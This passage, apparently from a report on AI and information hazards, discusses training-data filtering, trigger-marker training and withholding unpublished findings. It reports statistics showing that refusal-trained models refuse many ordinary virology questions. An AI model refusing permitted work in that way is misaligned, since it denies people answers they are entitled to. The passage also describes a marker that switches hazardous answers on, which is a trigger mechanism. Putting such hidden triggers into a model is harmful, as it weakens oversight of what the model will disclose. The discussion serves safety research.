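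Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the rest of biology. Their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the model filtered by words and phrases scored about as well as someone guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

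Models learn even from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Deleting a widely quoted passage from one website therefore probably has little effect on what the next model learns.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering training data is effective against some unwanted abilities and works better for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours. The drawbacks it lists include cost, filtering mistakes and lower-quality training data. Like the drug forums' automatic filter, a list of forbidden words will catch harmless material, such as vaccine research.

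#### A filtered model can still read

O'Brien and colleagues also gave their models a passage containing the answer to each question, and the filtered models did well. A model that never learned a fact can therefore still explain it after finding it on the web.

If a developer has kept a subject out of training, the model depends on what it can find by searching, and it can't open a page restricted to approved readers. An editor's decisions therefore matter more for a filtered model than for an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that a searching model adds much danger, since a person could run the same search. The study of novices at a computer suggests that this view is too optimistic, because people with only the internet did far worse than those who also had a model. But the study's one task that supplied the paper points the other way, so the question remains open.

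A filtered model's ability to use supplied text could also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could run such a model on its own servers and connect it to a restricted library for trusted users only. A vaccine researcher would get full answers, and everyone else would get a model that had never learned the material. Under the NTI framework, different users get different kinds of access to whole tools, and this setup would apply the same idea to knowledge.

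### Marking knowledge instead of removing it

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data also removes useful knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) proposes leaving the material in and putting a special marker in front of it. The model is then trained to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The company that runs the model never uses the marker when serving the public, so the model refuses by default.

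The table shows how one model answered open questions after different kinds of training. The ordinary virology questions test whether the safeguard also affects the model's answers on harmless subjects.

| Training | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous questions with usable dangerous detail in the answer | Ordinary virology questions refused | Ordinary virology questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
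| No added safeguard | 0.5% | 45% | 0% | 34% |
| Refusal training only | 95% | 3.5% | 48% | 22% |
| Marking | 88% | 6.9% | 30% | 30% |
| Unlearning, which tries to erase the knowledge afterwards | 0.4% | 14% | 0% | 25% |

Marking kept more of the useful answers, but refusal training alone let through about half as much dangerous detail. With refusal training alone, the model refused nearly half of the ordinary questions, and with marking it still refused almost a third. The unlearned model rarely refused anything and mostly gave wrong answers, some of which still contained dangerous details.

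Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the material it must refuse to discuss. They varied how many of the marked answers were correct across 24 training runs, and the models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to confine their refusals better to the hazardous questions. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which seems to contradict this. But the tasks differed. Recognising a medical question is fairly easy, while telling a dangerous virology question from a harmless one may require knowing the answer.

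Marking can protect a model only while it stays on its developer's servers. The dangerous knowledge is still in the model, so marking doesn't protect against someone who obtains a copy. It suits a company that already controls access, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. Maiwald and colleagues mention another approach, in which developers confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. Developers can then remove that part before a public release and keep a complete version for trusted users.

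### Facts that are already public

Deleting one copy of a widely available fact now protects very little. Existing models may have learned the fact, future ones can learn it from other copies, and a model with web access can find it in seconds. The deletion still has its usual drawbacks, including the chance of a scandal and the loss of any warnings or corrections that appeared with the fact.

One exception is a text that is public in theory but exists on one obscure page, where removing the page before anyone copies it can still work. Another is a compilation, which can be more dangerous than its parts. Models have made compilations easier to produce, so suppressing one achieves less than it used to. But the errors in the laboratory trial show why an expert-checked list is still more useful than one a novice gets from a model.

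Removing a video of a dangerous dare still prevents about as many injuries as it did before AI models, because teenagers who imitate dares see them in a feed and don't ask a model for them.

### Facts that nobody has published

Withholding matters more for new findings. A model can't repeat an unpublished measurement it has never had access to, although it may help someone make the same discovery. Once the finding is public, models can explain it to people who couldn't have understood the original paper, which increases the share of readers able to misuse it.

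By the earlier formula for a single misuser, if one reader in a million can and will misuse a text, the chance that 100,000 readers include such a person is 9.5%. If AI help triples that share, the chance rises to 26%. The tripling is only an illustration, since the trials measured test scores and laboratory skills, and few people who gain an ability want to do harm with it. But an editor who judges a paper by how many specialists could use it will now underestimate the danger.

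AI also helps defenders understand the paper and speeds up independent rediscovery, as it does with software flaws. Editors should therefore be more willing to withhold a new finding briefly while someone builds a defence, and more sceptical of plans that depend on keeping it secret for decades.

Raw data deserve particular care. Suppose a biology journal receives a paper that contains a standard laboratory method, a general conclusion about how a virus adapts, and new measurements of thousands of mutations. The method is probably in many textbooks and most large models, so cutting it would inconvenience honest readers for almost no benefit. Public health officials may need the conclusion. A specialised model would need the measurements to improve, and they are also the easiest part to move to restricted access without spoiling the paper.

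Even that protects only against people who lack such data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on Evo 2, points out that companies and states may train models on private collections that outsiders can't inspect. Journals have no influence over those collections.

The journal also has to decide before publication, because someone may train an open model on the measurements before it can withdraw them.
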